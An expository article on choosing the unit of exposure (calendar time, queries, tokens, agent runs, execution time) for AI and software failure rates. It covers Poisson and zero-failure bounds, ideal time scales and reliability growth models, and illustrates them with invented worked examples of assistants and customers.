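# Choosing the Unit of Exposure for AI Failure Rates: Calendar Time, Compute, Tokens or Queries

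## Failure rates and what they are divided by

A failure rate is the number of times a system failed divided by the amount of use over which the failures were counted. Engineers calculate failure rates for pumps, aircraft and telephone exchanges. AI developers and outside testers now do the same for language models, the programs behind chatbots, and for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Use can be measured in days, questions answered, words processed or other units, and the choice of unit can change which of two systems appears safer.

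### Failures, hazards and intensities

A failure is an event, defined in advance by the tester, in which the system does something it should not do or fails to do something it should. The measured failure rate depends on this definition. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave language models the same safety-related prompts many times and counted every response that the judge did not label safe and coherent as a failure, so gibberish counted as well as harmful advice. Counting only the harmful responses could give a lower rate from the same record.

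Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred, and the exposure unit is the unit it is measured in. Reliability statisticians also call this unit the time scale, even when it is a mile or a query.

Two related quantities describe how the risk of failure behaves as exposure builds up. A life insurer wants to know how likely a customer who has reached sixty is to die within the year. The engineer's equivalent is the hazard, the chance of failing in the next unit of exposure, given no failure so far. If F(t) is the share of units that have failed by exposure t, and f(t) is the speed at which that share is growing, the hazard is

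h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose 10 of 100 pumps break in the first month and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second. The number of breakdowns has fallen, but the hazard is still 10% a month.

Hazard suits things that fail once, but a chatbot can give a bad answer at noon and another at one o'clock. The natural quantity for such a system is the failure intensity, which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. If M(t) is the expected number of failures up to exposure t, the intensity is the slope of M at t.

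Sources differ on when the term "failure rate" applies. The NIST handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* reserves "failure rate" and "hazard rate" for items that fail once and are not repaired, and treats it as a mistake to apply either term to a repairable system. A glossary from Idaho National Laboratory allows "failure rate" in both cases. Readers comparing AI systems need the plain sense of the term, which is failures divided by exposure.

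### The Poisson model

The simplest model that connects a rate to a count is the Poisson model. It assumes that failures occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. The expected number of failures is then the rate λ times the exposure E, and the chance of exactly k failures is

P(k) = e^(−λE) (λE)^k / k!

An assistant that fails 30 times per million queries will fail 3 times on average in 100,000 queries. The chance of exactly 3 failures is about 22%, and the chance of none is about 5%, so seeing no failures in that many queries is unusual but quite possible.

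The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015), a chapter on testing US defence systems, gives the same relation and lists the assumptions behind it: a repair leaves the item as good as new, all items under test have the same failure distribution, and the failure rate is constant. The chapter also notes that no system has a single true mean time between failures, because reliability varies with the conditions and stresses it faces. For a language model, the conditions are largely the mix of inputs that users send, which engineers call the operational profile.

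When use comes as separate requests, or demands, the tester can give each one the same probability of failure. The expected number of failures is the number of requests times that probability, and for rare failures the arithmetic is almost the same as in the Poisson model. Broadwater models language-model responses this way but calls their independence a practical approximation. Shared model state or server trouble can make outputs fail together, and error bars that assume independence are then too narrow. Statisticians call failure counts overdispersed when they vary more than independent failures at a constant rate would.

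The precision of a failure rate depends much more on the number of failures than on the length of the test. According to NIST's handbook, the width of the uncertainty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of failures, so 5 failures among 10 items give more information than 2 failures among 1,000.

### The candidate units

Six units come up for AI systems, and each has its own way of counting.

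- **Calendar time** is the number of days or months between two dates, whether or not anyone was using the system.
- **Compute** is the amount of processing, for instance in chip-hours: the number of chips at work times the hours they ran.
- **Tokens** are the small pieces of text, a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes, and the count is the sum over all its inputs and outputs.
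- **Queries** are separate requests to the system, each of which counts once however long it is.
- **Runs** are attempts by an agent at one task, each of which counts once from start to stop.
- **Human working time** is the number of hours that a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system took on.

An example in the NIST handbook shows that the choice of unit matters even for ordinary machinery. A system was in service for two calendar months, ran for 800 hours and failed twice. That is one failure per calendar month, or one per 400 hours of operation. If the hourly rate holds, an owner who ran the same machine day and night, about 730 hours a month, should expect nearly two failures a month, so the monthly rate would be too low for that owner.

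### Two assistants compared

Two imaginary AI assistants, A and B, have each been in service for 30 days. A had 30 failures in 1 million queries and 3 billion tokens. B had 20 failures in 0.4 million queries and 4 billion tokens.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per day | 1.0 | 0.67 | B |
| Failures per million queries | 30 | 50 | A |
| Failures per billion tokens | 10 | 5 | B |

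All six figures are correct. Which assistant has the lower failure rate depends on the unit because A uses an average of 3,000 tokens per query and B uses 10,000. The failure rate per query equals the failure rate per token times the number of tokens per query. B fails half as often per token but uses more than three times as many tokens per query, so its failure rate per query is higher.

Failures per day also depend on how much each assistant is used. B answered fewer than half as many queries as A, and if A's users sent twice as many of the same kinds of query next month, A's failures per day would roughly double even if the model stayed the same. A clinic that expects to ask one of the assistants 10,000 patient questions would want the rate per query, provided its questions resemble the ones behind the table. A publisher with a fixed quantity of text to translate would find the rate per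 token more useful.

The choice of unit also changes how strong the evidence looks. If the two assistants really had equal rates per day, the Poisson model would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The probability is about one in ten if they had equal rates per query, and about one in fifty if they had equal rates per token. Using the usual 5% threshold on the same 50 failures, a reader would conclude that B is safer per token but find no significant difference per day or per query.

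### A test with no failures

Many tests end with no failures. The estimated rate is then zero whatever the exposure, and nobody should take that as the true rate, but the Poisson model gives an upper limit. At rate λ, the chance of no failures in n units of exposure is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% at λ = 2.996/n, or about 3/n, so the true rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases, and even at 20 it gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient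 had lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury. The upper limits on the rate of such injuries ran from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

For an AI system, the limit is in whatever unit the tester counted. Suppose a model answers 1 million test queries of 2,000 tokens each without a failure. The exposure is 1 million queries or 2 billion tokens, so the limit is 3 failures per million queries or 1.5 per billion tokens. These limits are equivalent at that query length but differ for longer queries. At 10,000 tokens per query, the per-token limit becomes 15 failures per million queries, while the per-query limit is still 3. The test results cannot show which limit applies, because every test query had the same length.

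Limits of this size already appear in work on language models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates how often models get templated questions wrong. For pairs of model and template with no failures, it reports a range of 0 to 5.3 failures per million. An upper limit of 5.3 per million at 95% confidence requires at least 565,000 answers without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that queries in deployment often outnumber test queries by orders of magnitude. Even a limit of 3 per million is compatible with 3,000 failures in a billion queries.

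With agents, a count of attempts is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous capabilities, where the event to guard against is the agent succeeding, for example at acquiring resources it should not have. Testers split the task into ordered milestones, start the agent from a prepared state before each one and record whether it gets through. If the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task in a deployment of up to 169 attempts, provided every failed attempt sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts.

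An attempt in these figures is one try at one milestone. A full trial that fails at the third milestone uses three attempts, so reading 169 as a number of trials would overstate what the test established. The calculation also assumes that the agent in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, which the test does not check.

### Units that vary with the system

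Engineers have long accepted that the denominator of a failure rate need not be time. Electropedia's *failure rate* (2017), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the rate per unit of time but allows distance or cycles of operation where they are more relevant. UT Austin's *Reliability and Availability Definitions* (1999) uses "natural unit" for a unit tied to what a program produces, such as pages, transactions or telephone calls. O'Reilly's *Reliability measurement*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, treats failures per request as independent of the period over which the requests arrive.

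Statisticians have applied the idea to AI. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the usual definition of reliability, which involves failure, time and environment, and suggests that the measure of time should differ from case to case. For a whole AI system, it suggests that use cycles may be more appropriate than calendar time. For an algorithm inside a larger product, it prefers the number of times the algorithm is evaluated or called. For self-driving cars, it prefers miles driven, for which there is a long record of road data. The paper makes these suggestions in a few sentences, on grounds of plausibility, and does not compare the units on the same failures.

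Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, go further for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images. Their example is a chatbot that writes code on request, which they judge by whether the code does what the prompt asked. For such systems, they write, "a time component may be less meaningful", and they would look at the overall error rate instead. Yili Hong is an author of both papers.

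This is a sound objection to clock time, but an error rate is still failures divided by some measure of exposure, which in the chatbot example is the number of prompts. That measure works well when prompts are alike, but less well when one asks for a single line of code and the next sets an agent working for hours, because the rate counts both as one unit.

Defence testers face a similar mixture of continuous operation and one-time events. The National Research Council's chapter describes cruise missiles that aircraft carry on long flights, without live warheads, to find out how often they fail in the air. For the flight, the chapter suggests a mean time between failures, which testers can apply to short or long missions. For launch, target recognition and detonation, which each happen once, it suggests separate trials and a probability of success.

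## What makes one unit of exposure better than another

Assistants A and B swapped ranks when the unit changed from queries to tokens, and nothing in the counts showed which unit to trust. Statisticians who study lifetimes have met the same problem with cars, whose age can be measured in months or miles, and with aircraft, whose age can be measured in years, flight hours or landings. In *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, Farewell and Cox (1979) looked for a single scale that would explain simply when failures happen. As an example, they combined a woman's age with the time since the birth of her first child to study when breast cancer appears.

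A good time scale makes scientific sense and captures most of the variation in failure times among items that are used differently, according to Duchesne and Lawless's *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (2000), as summarised by Syamsundar, Naikan and Wu in *Alternative scales in reliability models for a repairable system* (2020).

### The ideal time scale

Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, a doctoral thesis, gave the idea an exact form. Take a population of similar items that people use in different ways. Let X be the age in days at which an item fails, and let Z be the full record of its use, for instance how many miles it had covered by each date. A time scale is any rule that turns the age and the record so far into a number that never goes down. The scale is ideal if

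Pr(X ≥ x | Z) = G(t),

where t is the exposure that the item has built up by day x, and G is a decreasing function that is the same for every record of use. If miles were the ideal scale for brake pads, a taxi that covered 40,000 miles in one year and a family car that took five years over them would have the same chance of still running on their first pads.

Lifetimes measured in an ideal unit are therefore statistically independent of how the items were used. Testers can check this by comparing heavily and lightly used items after converting their lifetimes to the new unit. If one group still tends to fail earlier, the unit is not ideal.

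Duchesne proves that an ideal scale always exists. The chance of surviving to day x can always be written as e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the total hazard the item has passed through by that day, given its use. H never decreases, so it is a time scale, and it is ideal because the chance of survival depends only on H.

A tester can't use this directly, because calculating H requires knowing the hazard under every pattern of use, which is what the test was meant to find out. For an assistant that fails repeatedly, the equivalent would be to measure exposure in expected failures, which would give every assistant a failure rate of exactly 1. The practical question is whether some quantity that a tester can read from a log, such as tokens, comes close to the ideal.

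An ideal scale also remains ideal after any transformation that preserves order, so if miles are ideal, miles squared are too. But dividing failures by exposure makes sense only if the expected number of failures grows in proportion to exposure. Flight hours could be the ideal scale for a wing even though old wings crack more often per hour than new ones. An hourly rate measured on young aircraft would then be too low for an ageing fleet.

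### Adding two units together

When no single unit is ideal, a combination may be. The simplest combinations use only totals. Suppose two five-year-old cars have each covered 50,000 miles, but one covered almost all of them in its first year. In a collapsible model, both cars have the same chance of having survived, because survival depends only on age and total mileage, not on when the miles were driven. According to Duchesne, the statistician David Oakes introduced collapsibility in 1995. Oakes returned to it in *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility* (2026).

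The most common collapsible scale is a weighted sum, t = x + ηy, where x and y are two measures of use and η converts units of y into units of x. Duchesne illustrates it with an imaginary model of smoking in which each pack of cigarettes ages a person by one day. A 50-year-old who has smoked 3,650 packs is then "as old as" a 60-year-old who has never smoked. Tokens and queries can be combined the same way, with each query counting as some fixed number of extra tokens.

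Whether totals are enough depends on how failures come about. Duchesne and Rosenthal (2003), in *On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models*, point out that the harm done by time and use has to be cumulative and permanent. They also consider items that do not wear out and fail only through chance events, with a hazard that depends on the date and on the current rate of use θ. Such a model is collapsible if and only if the hazard has the form

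λ₀(t) + βθ,

which is a straight line in the rate of use.

This case resembles an AI service whose model isn't being changed. Let θ be tokens per day. If the daily hazard is proportional to θ, with λ₀ = 0, tokens alone are the ideal unit. If there is also a constant daily risk unrelated to traffic, such as a faulty overnight database update, the ideal unit is a mixture of tokens and days. If heavy traffic overloads the servers and makes each token riskier, the hazard is no longer linear in θ, and no combination of total tokens and total days is ideal.

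The theorem applies to usage that builds up smoothly. Duchesne and Rosenthal expect it to hold for counts large enough to approximate with a smooth curve, but not for small counts. They also describe a general test of collapsibility as an open problem.

### The smallest coefficient of variation

In *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993), Khaim Kordonsky and Ilya Gertsbakh compute the coefficient of variation of the lifetimes under many weighted sums of the available units and pick the sum that makes it smallest. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it measures spread without regard to the size of the unit.

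Gertsbakh's memoir of his teacher, *Kh. B. Kordonsky*, gives an example with operating hours and operating cycles. A quarter of the devices go through five cycles an hour and fail at 1,000 hours, half go through one cycle an hour and fail at 3,000 hours, and the rest go through one cycle every five hours and fail at 5,000 hours. The lifetimes have a coefficient of variation of 0.47 whether measured in hours or in cycles. But hours plus cycles total 6,000 at every failure, so the coefficient for the sum is zero. (Gertsbakh prints one cycle every four hours for the last group, which does not fit this total.)

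The better scale saves money. Suppose each renewal costs $1,000 and the owner must prevent every failure. An owner who counts only hours has to renew every device just before 1,000 hours, which costs $1 per hour of operation. Renewing just before hours plus cycles reach 6,000 costs $0.47 per hour on average. Similarly, in a numerical study of equipment subject to operating time and shocks, Kordonsky and Gertsbakh (1997) found that the combination of the two that gave the best maintenance schedule also had the smallest coefficient of variation.

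It is not obvious that a small spread should point to an ideal scale, and Duchesne remarks on the gap before closing it for a broad class of models. The reason is short. Suppose each item is used at a steady rate. In these models, its lifetime in a wrong unit is its lifetime T in the ideal unit multiplied by a factor R that depends only on how it was used. T and R are independent, so

1 + CV²(wrong unit) = (1 + CV²(T)) × (1 + CV²(R)).

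Measuring exposure in the wrong unit adds the variation in usage to the variation in lifetimes, so the ideal unit is the candidate for which lifetimes have the smallest coefficient of variation.

The method did well on a laboratory experiment that Duchesne reanalysed. Thirty steel specimens, in six groups, went through repeated loading with very different mixtures of high and low stress. Minimising the coefficient of variation gave an exchange rate of 6.77, so one high-stress cycle did about as much damage as 6.77 low-stress ones. Four other estimation methods gave between 6.59 and 6.97. When Duchesne plotted the lifetimes in this scale against features of the loading, he saw no trend, as an ideal scale requires.

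The method worked less well in a similar experiment with 49 aluminium specimens and seven loading programmes. It again returned an exchange rate, about 11.5, but lifetimes on the combined scale still differed between programmes by more than chance would explain (p = 0.013). Other formulas for combining the same two counts did no better. The method always returns the best scale in the family it is given, even when, as here, none of them fits the data.

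#### Flight hours or landings

In the best-known use of the method, the choice of unit settled what was causing cracks in aircraft where the wing joins the fuselage. Some engineers blamed high-frequency resonance from engine noise, and others blamed the stress of landing. The two causes required completely different remedies. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh reasoned that the ideal scale would be flight hours if resonance was the cause and the number of landings if landing stress was.

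They had inspection records for 16 aircraft with two joints each. By the last inspection, 15 of the 32 joints had cracked, but the exact times were unknown. They fitted three standard lifetime distributions in flight hours and in landings. Under all three, the coefficient of variation was smaller in flight hours, which suggested that resonance caused the cracks. Duchesne later fitted scales that combined hours and landings, and each time the 95% confidence interval included the scale that used flight hours alone. The data were few and coarse, but the two methods agreed.

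That comparison was possible because the aircraft had made different numbers of landings for the hours they flew. Duchesne shows the opposite case with the days and miles at failure of 40 locomotive motors. The locomotives all worked at much the same pace, so a straight line through the origin accounted for 97.6% of the variation in mileage. The confidence interval for the weight on miles ran from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so it was impossible to tell from the data whether days, miles or some mixture of the two was the better unit. The imaginary test of a million queries, all of 2,000 tokens, had the same weakness.

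### The external-usage assumption

All these methods assume that usage is external, meaning that the coming failure does not change it. Duchesne requires the record of use to be determined independently of the time of failure. Air pollution in a city meets this condition for a resident's lungs, and mileage roughly meets it for a car. Wear on a part does not, because wear is a symptom of the coming failure.

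Mileage can break the assumption too. A driver who hears the brakes grinding may leave the car at home for a month, so the low mileage is partly an effect of the bad brakes. An analyst who treated it as the driver's habit, independent of the brakes, would conclude that cars with little use fail at unusually low mileages.

An AI agent that has gone wrong may instead use many more tokens before it stops, so failure can increase the measured exposure. For a chatbot, the length of the user's question doesn't depend on whether the chatbot fails, but the length of its answer may.

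### Systems that do not wear out

Steel specimens and wings accumulate damage, so their lifetimes cluster together when measured in the right unit. A language model with fixed weights does not accumulate such damage. If its millionth query is no more likely to fail than its first, the hazard is a constant λ, and the exposure until the next failure follows an exponential distribution. The mean and standard deviation of that distribution are both 1/λ, so the coefficient of variation is 1 even in the ideal unit.

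This removes most of the method's power. Suppose that tokens are the ideal unit and that half the customers send queries twice as long as the other half. By the formula above, counting in queries multiplies 1 + CV² by 1.11. For a system that always failed after exactly the same number of tokens, the CV would rise from 0 to 0.33, which would be easy to detect. For a system with a constant hazard, it would rise only from 1 to 1.11. That increase is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.14 for a CV near 1 estimated from 50 observed lifetimes.

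Duchesne simulated 2,000 samples of 102 lifetimes in each of several settings to compare minimum coefficient of variation with maximum likelihood, the standard method when the form of the distribution is known. The two were almost equally precise when the hazard rose steeply with age. With a constant hazard, the minimum-variation estimates were still centred on the right value, but the method was only 55% to 63% as efficient, so it would need roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as many failures for the same precision.

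A service that keeps running after it fails also has no single lifetime to measure. Syamsundar and colleagues note that Kordonsky and Gertsbakh treated aircraft as if they were never repaired, and they propose scales for repairable systems that count use either from new or from the last failure. If the hazard is constant, the choice of starting point makes no difference. The data are then a number of failures and an amount of exposure for each customer, and three tests suit such data.

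### Three tests on invented customers

Suppose six organisations used the same assistant for the same 30 days. They sent queries of very different lengths, and the provider counted every failure.

| Customer | Queries | Tokens per query | Tokens (billions) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | 50,000 | 8,000 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Publisher | 100,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Software company | 200,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 22 |
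| Bank | 400,000 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 27 |
| Travel agency | 800,000 | 2,000 | 1.6 | 27 |
| Phone company | 1,600,000 | 1,500 | 2.4 | 49 |

Together they had 144 failures in 3.15 million queries and 7.2 billion tokens, which is 46 per million queries or 20 per billion tokens. The rate per million queries ranges from 31 for the phone company to 220 for the law firm. The rate per billion tokens varies much less, from 13 to 28.

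#### The slope

If a unit is suitable for a failure rate, twice the exposure should bring twice the expected failures. The tester fits

log(expected failures) = a + b log(exposure)

and asks whether b is 1. Road-safety analysts fit the same equation to crashes and miles. Poisson regression is the usual way to do it, since it can handle customers with no failures, for whom the logarithm of the count does not exist.

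The slope b is 0.46 for queries, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.61. Doubling the number of queries goes with only 38% more failures, because the customers who ask most ask the shortest questions. For tokens, b is 0.96, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.27. This is compatible with 1, but six customers are too few to rule out a slope such as 0.7. No slope can be estimated for days, because every customer had 30 of them.

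A slope of 1 does not prove that the unit is right. If query length had been unrelated to the number of queries, queries would also have had a slope near 1, but customers would have been scattered widely around the line. The scatter therefore needs a separate test.

#### The dispersion

We first calculate how many failures each of the six customers should have had if they all shared one failure rate in a given unit. For each customer, we square the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divide by the expected number. We then add up the results and divide by the number of customers minus one. Independent failures at a constant rate give a value of about 1, and with six customers a value above 2.2 comes up by chance only one time in twenty.

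| Unit | Slope b (95% interval) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Days | cannot be estimated | 8.9 |
| Queries | 0.46 (0.31 to 0.61) | 13.7 |
| Tokens | 0.96 (0.64 to 1.27) | 0.8 |

The failure rate per token varies no more than chance would predict, while the rates per day and per query vary far more. The rate per day varies less than the rate per query here, so a provider that had never logged tokens might have chosen failures per day, even though that unit is also plainly wrong.

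The comparison needs a fair number of failures. With only one or two per customer, random variation would hide the differences between units, and all three might pass. A high value in every unit suggests that the customers differ in something other than the amount of use.

The most likely confounder is what customers ask about. A law firm's questions may be harder as well as longer, in which case failures caused by difficulty would be attributed to token count. A tester who controls the inputs can separate the two effects by asking the same questions in shorter and longer versions. A provider with only customer logs can compare long and short queries from the same customer.

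#### Predictions for a different kind of customer

The most demanding test is to estimate the rates from existing customers, hold them fixed, and predict the failures of new customers who use the system differently. Suppose two more organisations join the following month, an archive that sends 40,000 queries of 20,000 tokens each and a bus company that sends 3 million queries of 200 tokens each.

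| New customer | Predicted from queries | Predicted from tokens | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Bus company | 137 | 12 | 26 |

The prediction from queries is off by a factor of seven for the archive and five for the bus company, in opposite directions. The prediction from tokens is good for the archive but too low for the bus company. If the bus company's true expected number of failures were 12, the chance of seeing 26 or more would be about 3 in 10,000.

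Tokens worked as the unit in two tests on the first six customers but failed on a seventh or eighth whose queries were much shorter than any seen before. A plausible explanation is that each query carries a fixed risk, such as misreading the request, however few tokens follow. With queries of 1,500 tokens or more, that risk would have been too small a part of the total to notice.

A weighted sum of the two units can fix this. A rate of 18 failures per billion tokens plus 5 per million queries predicts 145 failures for the first six customers, 15 for the archive and 26 for the bus company, all close to the actual counts. This is the same as measuring exposure in tokens and adding about 280 tokens for every query. But the two rates were chosen after seeing the data from all eight customers, so the good fit is weak evidence. The combined unit still needs to be tested on a ninth customer, preferably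 one with another unusual pattern of use.

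## Why software testers moved from calendar time to execution time

Unlike a brake pad, a program does not wear out, and its mistakes stay the same unless someone changes it. A program under test still fails more often in some weeks than in others, because programmers are repairing it and testers do not run it the same amount every week. To tell whether the repairs were working, engineers had to separate these two effects, and from 1975 many did so by measuring exposure in hours of processor time instead of days.

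In software testing, a fault is a mistake in the program, often called a bug, and a failure happens when the program runs into one. Reliability growth is the fall in failure intensity as programmers find and fix faults. A growth model is a formula for that fall. Testers fit it to the failures recorded so far and use it to forecast how many more will occur.

### Calendar time before 1975

*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) describes three ways to measure a program's time. Calendar time passes whether or not the computer is on. Clock time runs from the start to the end of the program's work, excluding periods when the machine is shut down. Execution time is the processor time the program uses. A program that runs for eight hours using a quarter of the processor's time has eight hours of clock time and two hours of execution time.

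According to Lyu, every software reliability model up to 1975 used calendar time, and the models did not carry over well between projects. In 1972, Shooman had to make a key parameter depend on how the project's staffing changed over time, and the best formula for this differed between projects. The same year, Schneidewind advised engineers to try several distributions on each project and keep the best fit.

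John Musa, an engineer at Bell Labs, thought calendar time was the wrong unit because running a program is what exposes its faults. In *A theory of software reliability and its application*, Musa (1975) measured the time between failures in execution time and applied the method to four medium-sized software projects. Musa and Ackerman (1989) later wrote in *Quantifying Software Validation*, "A piece of software that is never executed never fails."

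Suppose testers run a program for 40 hours in one week and see 8 failures. The next week the test machine breaks down, so they run the program for only 5 hours and see 1 failure. Failures per week have fallen by 87.5%, but the program failed 0.2 times per hour of running in both weeks, so there is no sign that it has improved.

Project managers still need dates, so Musa added a separate calculation that converts execution time into calendar time based on the testers and machines available. Musa and Ackerman describe a program that had failed 98 times in 11 hours of execution time, spread over 73 days. Their model's best estimate was that the program needed another 4.9 hours of execution time to reach its target, which would take 3.3 days, with the testers running it about ten times as many hours per day as before. Projecting the remaining work from the first 73 days would have given about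 a month.

### The basic and logarithmic models

Let τ be execution time and μ the number of failures expected so far. Musa's basic model assumes that all faults are equally likely to cause failures, so every repair lowers the failure intensity by the same amount. The intensity starts at λ0 and reaches zero after ν0 failures. This gives

λ(τ) = λ0 exp(−λ0τ/ν0), with μ(τ) = ν0 (1 − exp(−λ0τ/ν0)).

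Musa and Kazuhira Okumoto proposed the logarithmic model in 1984. It assumes that some faults cause failures much more often than others. Testers tend to meet the troublesome faults first, so early repairs help more than late ones, and each repair lowers the intensity by the same proportion instead of the same amount. If θ is that proportion (strictly, the fall in the logarithm of the intensity per failure), then

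λ(τ) = λ0 / (λ0θτ + 1), with μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(λ0θτ + 1).

Suppose a program starts at λ0 = 10 failures per hour, with ν0 = 100 in the basic model and θ = 0.05 in the logarithmic model.

| Execution time (hours) | Basic: failures per hour | Logarithmic: failures per hour | Basic: failures so far | Logarithmic: failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 1.67 | 63 | 36 |
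| 50 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 99 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.20 | 100 | 79 |

At 10 hours the logarithmic model gives the lower failure intensity. At 100 hours it still predicts a failure about every 5 hours, while the basic model predicts one every 2,200 hours. A tester who chose the wrong model could badly misjudge when to stop testing, even if they measured exposure in the right unit.

The evidence on which model is better is mixed. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The failure rates of individual faults varied widely, and the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line as faults were corrected. Both results fit the logarithmic model and contradict the basic one. In *Software Reliability Growth*, a university lecture, Malaiya (2020) reports a comparison on data from many projects. The logarithmic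 model was the most accurate, and the basic model, which he calls exponential, was moderately accurate. Both tended to underestimate the number of defects testers would eventually find.

But Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, found the opposite in a study of four software releases at the computer maker Tandem. For the first release, the basic model predicted a total of 133 defects and the logarithmic model predicted 160. The actual number after a year of use was 134. The logarithmic model has no upper limit on the number of failures, so Wood had to derive its total indirectly, which weakens the comparison.

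The order in which testers exercise a program's functions may explain part of the disagreement. Trachtenberg (1985), in *The Linear Software Reliability Model and Uniform Testing*, simulated the testing of a program with many functions. Testing the functions in random order or in rotation made the failure rate fall linearly with the number of faults found, as in the basic model. Testing some functions far more often than others made the rate fall exponentially with the number found, as in the logarithmic model. Testing each function exhaustively before moving to the next kept the rate flat, so a growth model would have shown no progress even though testers kept finding faults.

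In ordinary use, a program's functions rarely all run equally often. Dwyer reports that Trachtenberg thought the straight-line model suited software in operation if the least used functions ran at least 25% as often as the most used. Musa and Ackerman recommend the logarithmic model when the mix of inputs (the operational profile) is very uneven.

Hardware engineers had a growth model of their own. In 1964 J. T. Duane, of General Electric, noticed that the cumulative failure rates of several kinds of equipment fell along straight lines when he plotted them against operating time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow turned the pattern into a statistical model in the 1970s. The expected number of failures by time t is (t/η)^β, and the intensity is

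λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1).

The equipment is improving if β is below 1 and getting worse if β is above 1. At β = 1 the model reduces to the Poisson model with a constant rate.

### The same failures per hour and per week

Changing the unit can alter the shape of a growth curve as well as its scale. Suppose the program in the basic model, with λ0 = 10 and ν0 = 100, is tested in a laboratory that is still being set up. The testers run it more each week, so that total execution time after t weeks is τ = t² hours. At time t they are running it 2t hours a week, so the failure rate per week is 2t times the rate per hour of execution.

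| End of week | Execution time so far (hours) | Failures per week | Failures per hour of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.1 | 9.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 26.8 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 9 | 24.4 | 4.07 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.2 | 2.02 |

The failure intensity per hour falls throughout, but the weekly intensity rises until early in the third week, so a manager who saw only the weekly column might conclude that the repairs were making the program worse. The weekly figure would also mislead a customer who runs the program for fewer hours than the laboratory does.

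Plotted against calendar weeks, the cumulative number of failures forms an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Plotted against execution hours, it rises fastest at the start and then slows down. Some software reliability models assume an S-shaped curve, and engineers sometimes explain the shape by saying that testers are learning the program. In this example, the program and the repairs follow the basic model exactly, and the S shape comes entirely from the increase in execution hours each week.

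The power law gives a starker result. If β is 0.6 in execution hours and execution time again grows as the square of the number of weeks, the expected number of failures is proportional to t^1.2, so β is 1.2 in weeks. The failure rate therefore falls per execution hour but rises per week, and the power law fits equally well in both units.

The shape of a single program's growth curve cannot identify the best unit, because a poor fit may mean that either the unit or the formula is wrong, and a flexible enough formula will fit in any unit. Forecasts give better evidence. A tester can fit the model in each unit partway through testing and check which unit gives the best predictions of what happens next.

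### The evidence for execution time

Lyu says there is substantial evidence that growth models work better in execution time than in calendar time, citing Hecht (1981), Musa and Okumoto (1984) and Trachtenberg (1985). These sources are not fully independent, because Musa had proposed using execution time himself and Trachtenberg was summarizing earlier studies.

Trachtenberg's summary is still useful because the three models he considered have the same form, in which the rate of finding faults falls linearly as more are found. Jelinski and Moranda's model measures that rate per unit of calendar time, Shooman's per unit of staff effort and Musa's per unit of computer time. Published studies generally found that failure rates during testing fitted Musa's model best, Shooman's next and Jelinski and Moranda's least well. Since the formulas are alike, the unit is the natural explanation for the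 difference in fit.

Musa's own work also supports the theory. *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability* (1979) tests most of the theory's assumptions on data from development projects and from software running in a computing centre. *Software Reliability Modeling* reports that engineers had tried the model on more than 20 systems. This shows that execution time worked on a wide range of software, but a theory can pass such tests without being compared with its rivals on the same failures.

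In the Tandem study, Wood compared units on the same failures, recording weeks of testing, number of test cases and hours of processor time. The study counted distinct defects, so ten reports of the same bug counted once. Wood then fitted the basic model's curve in each unit and checked whether the predicted total number of defects settled down during testing and whether it agreed with the number known after a year in use.

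| Release | Exposure unit | Defects found in testing | Predicted total at end of testing | Total after a year in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Execution time | 42 | 52 | 51 |
| 4 | Calendar time | 42 | 85 | 51 |
| 3 | Execution time | 61 | 84 | 81 |
| 3 | Test cases | 61 | 132 | 81 |

For release 4, the calendar-time model produced no prediction until week 15 of 19. It then predicted 457 defects, and the prediction fell every week until it reached 85. The execution-time prediction stayed between 44 and 52 from week 12 onwards. The last three weeks of testing contributed fewer than 300 of the 11,305 execution hours. Few new defects turned up in those weeks, and the calendar-time model lowered its prediction as a result, although the testers had hardly been running the software.

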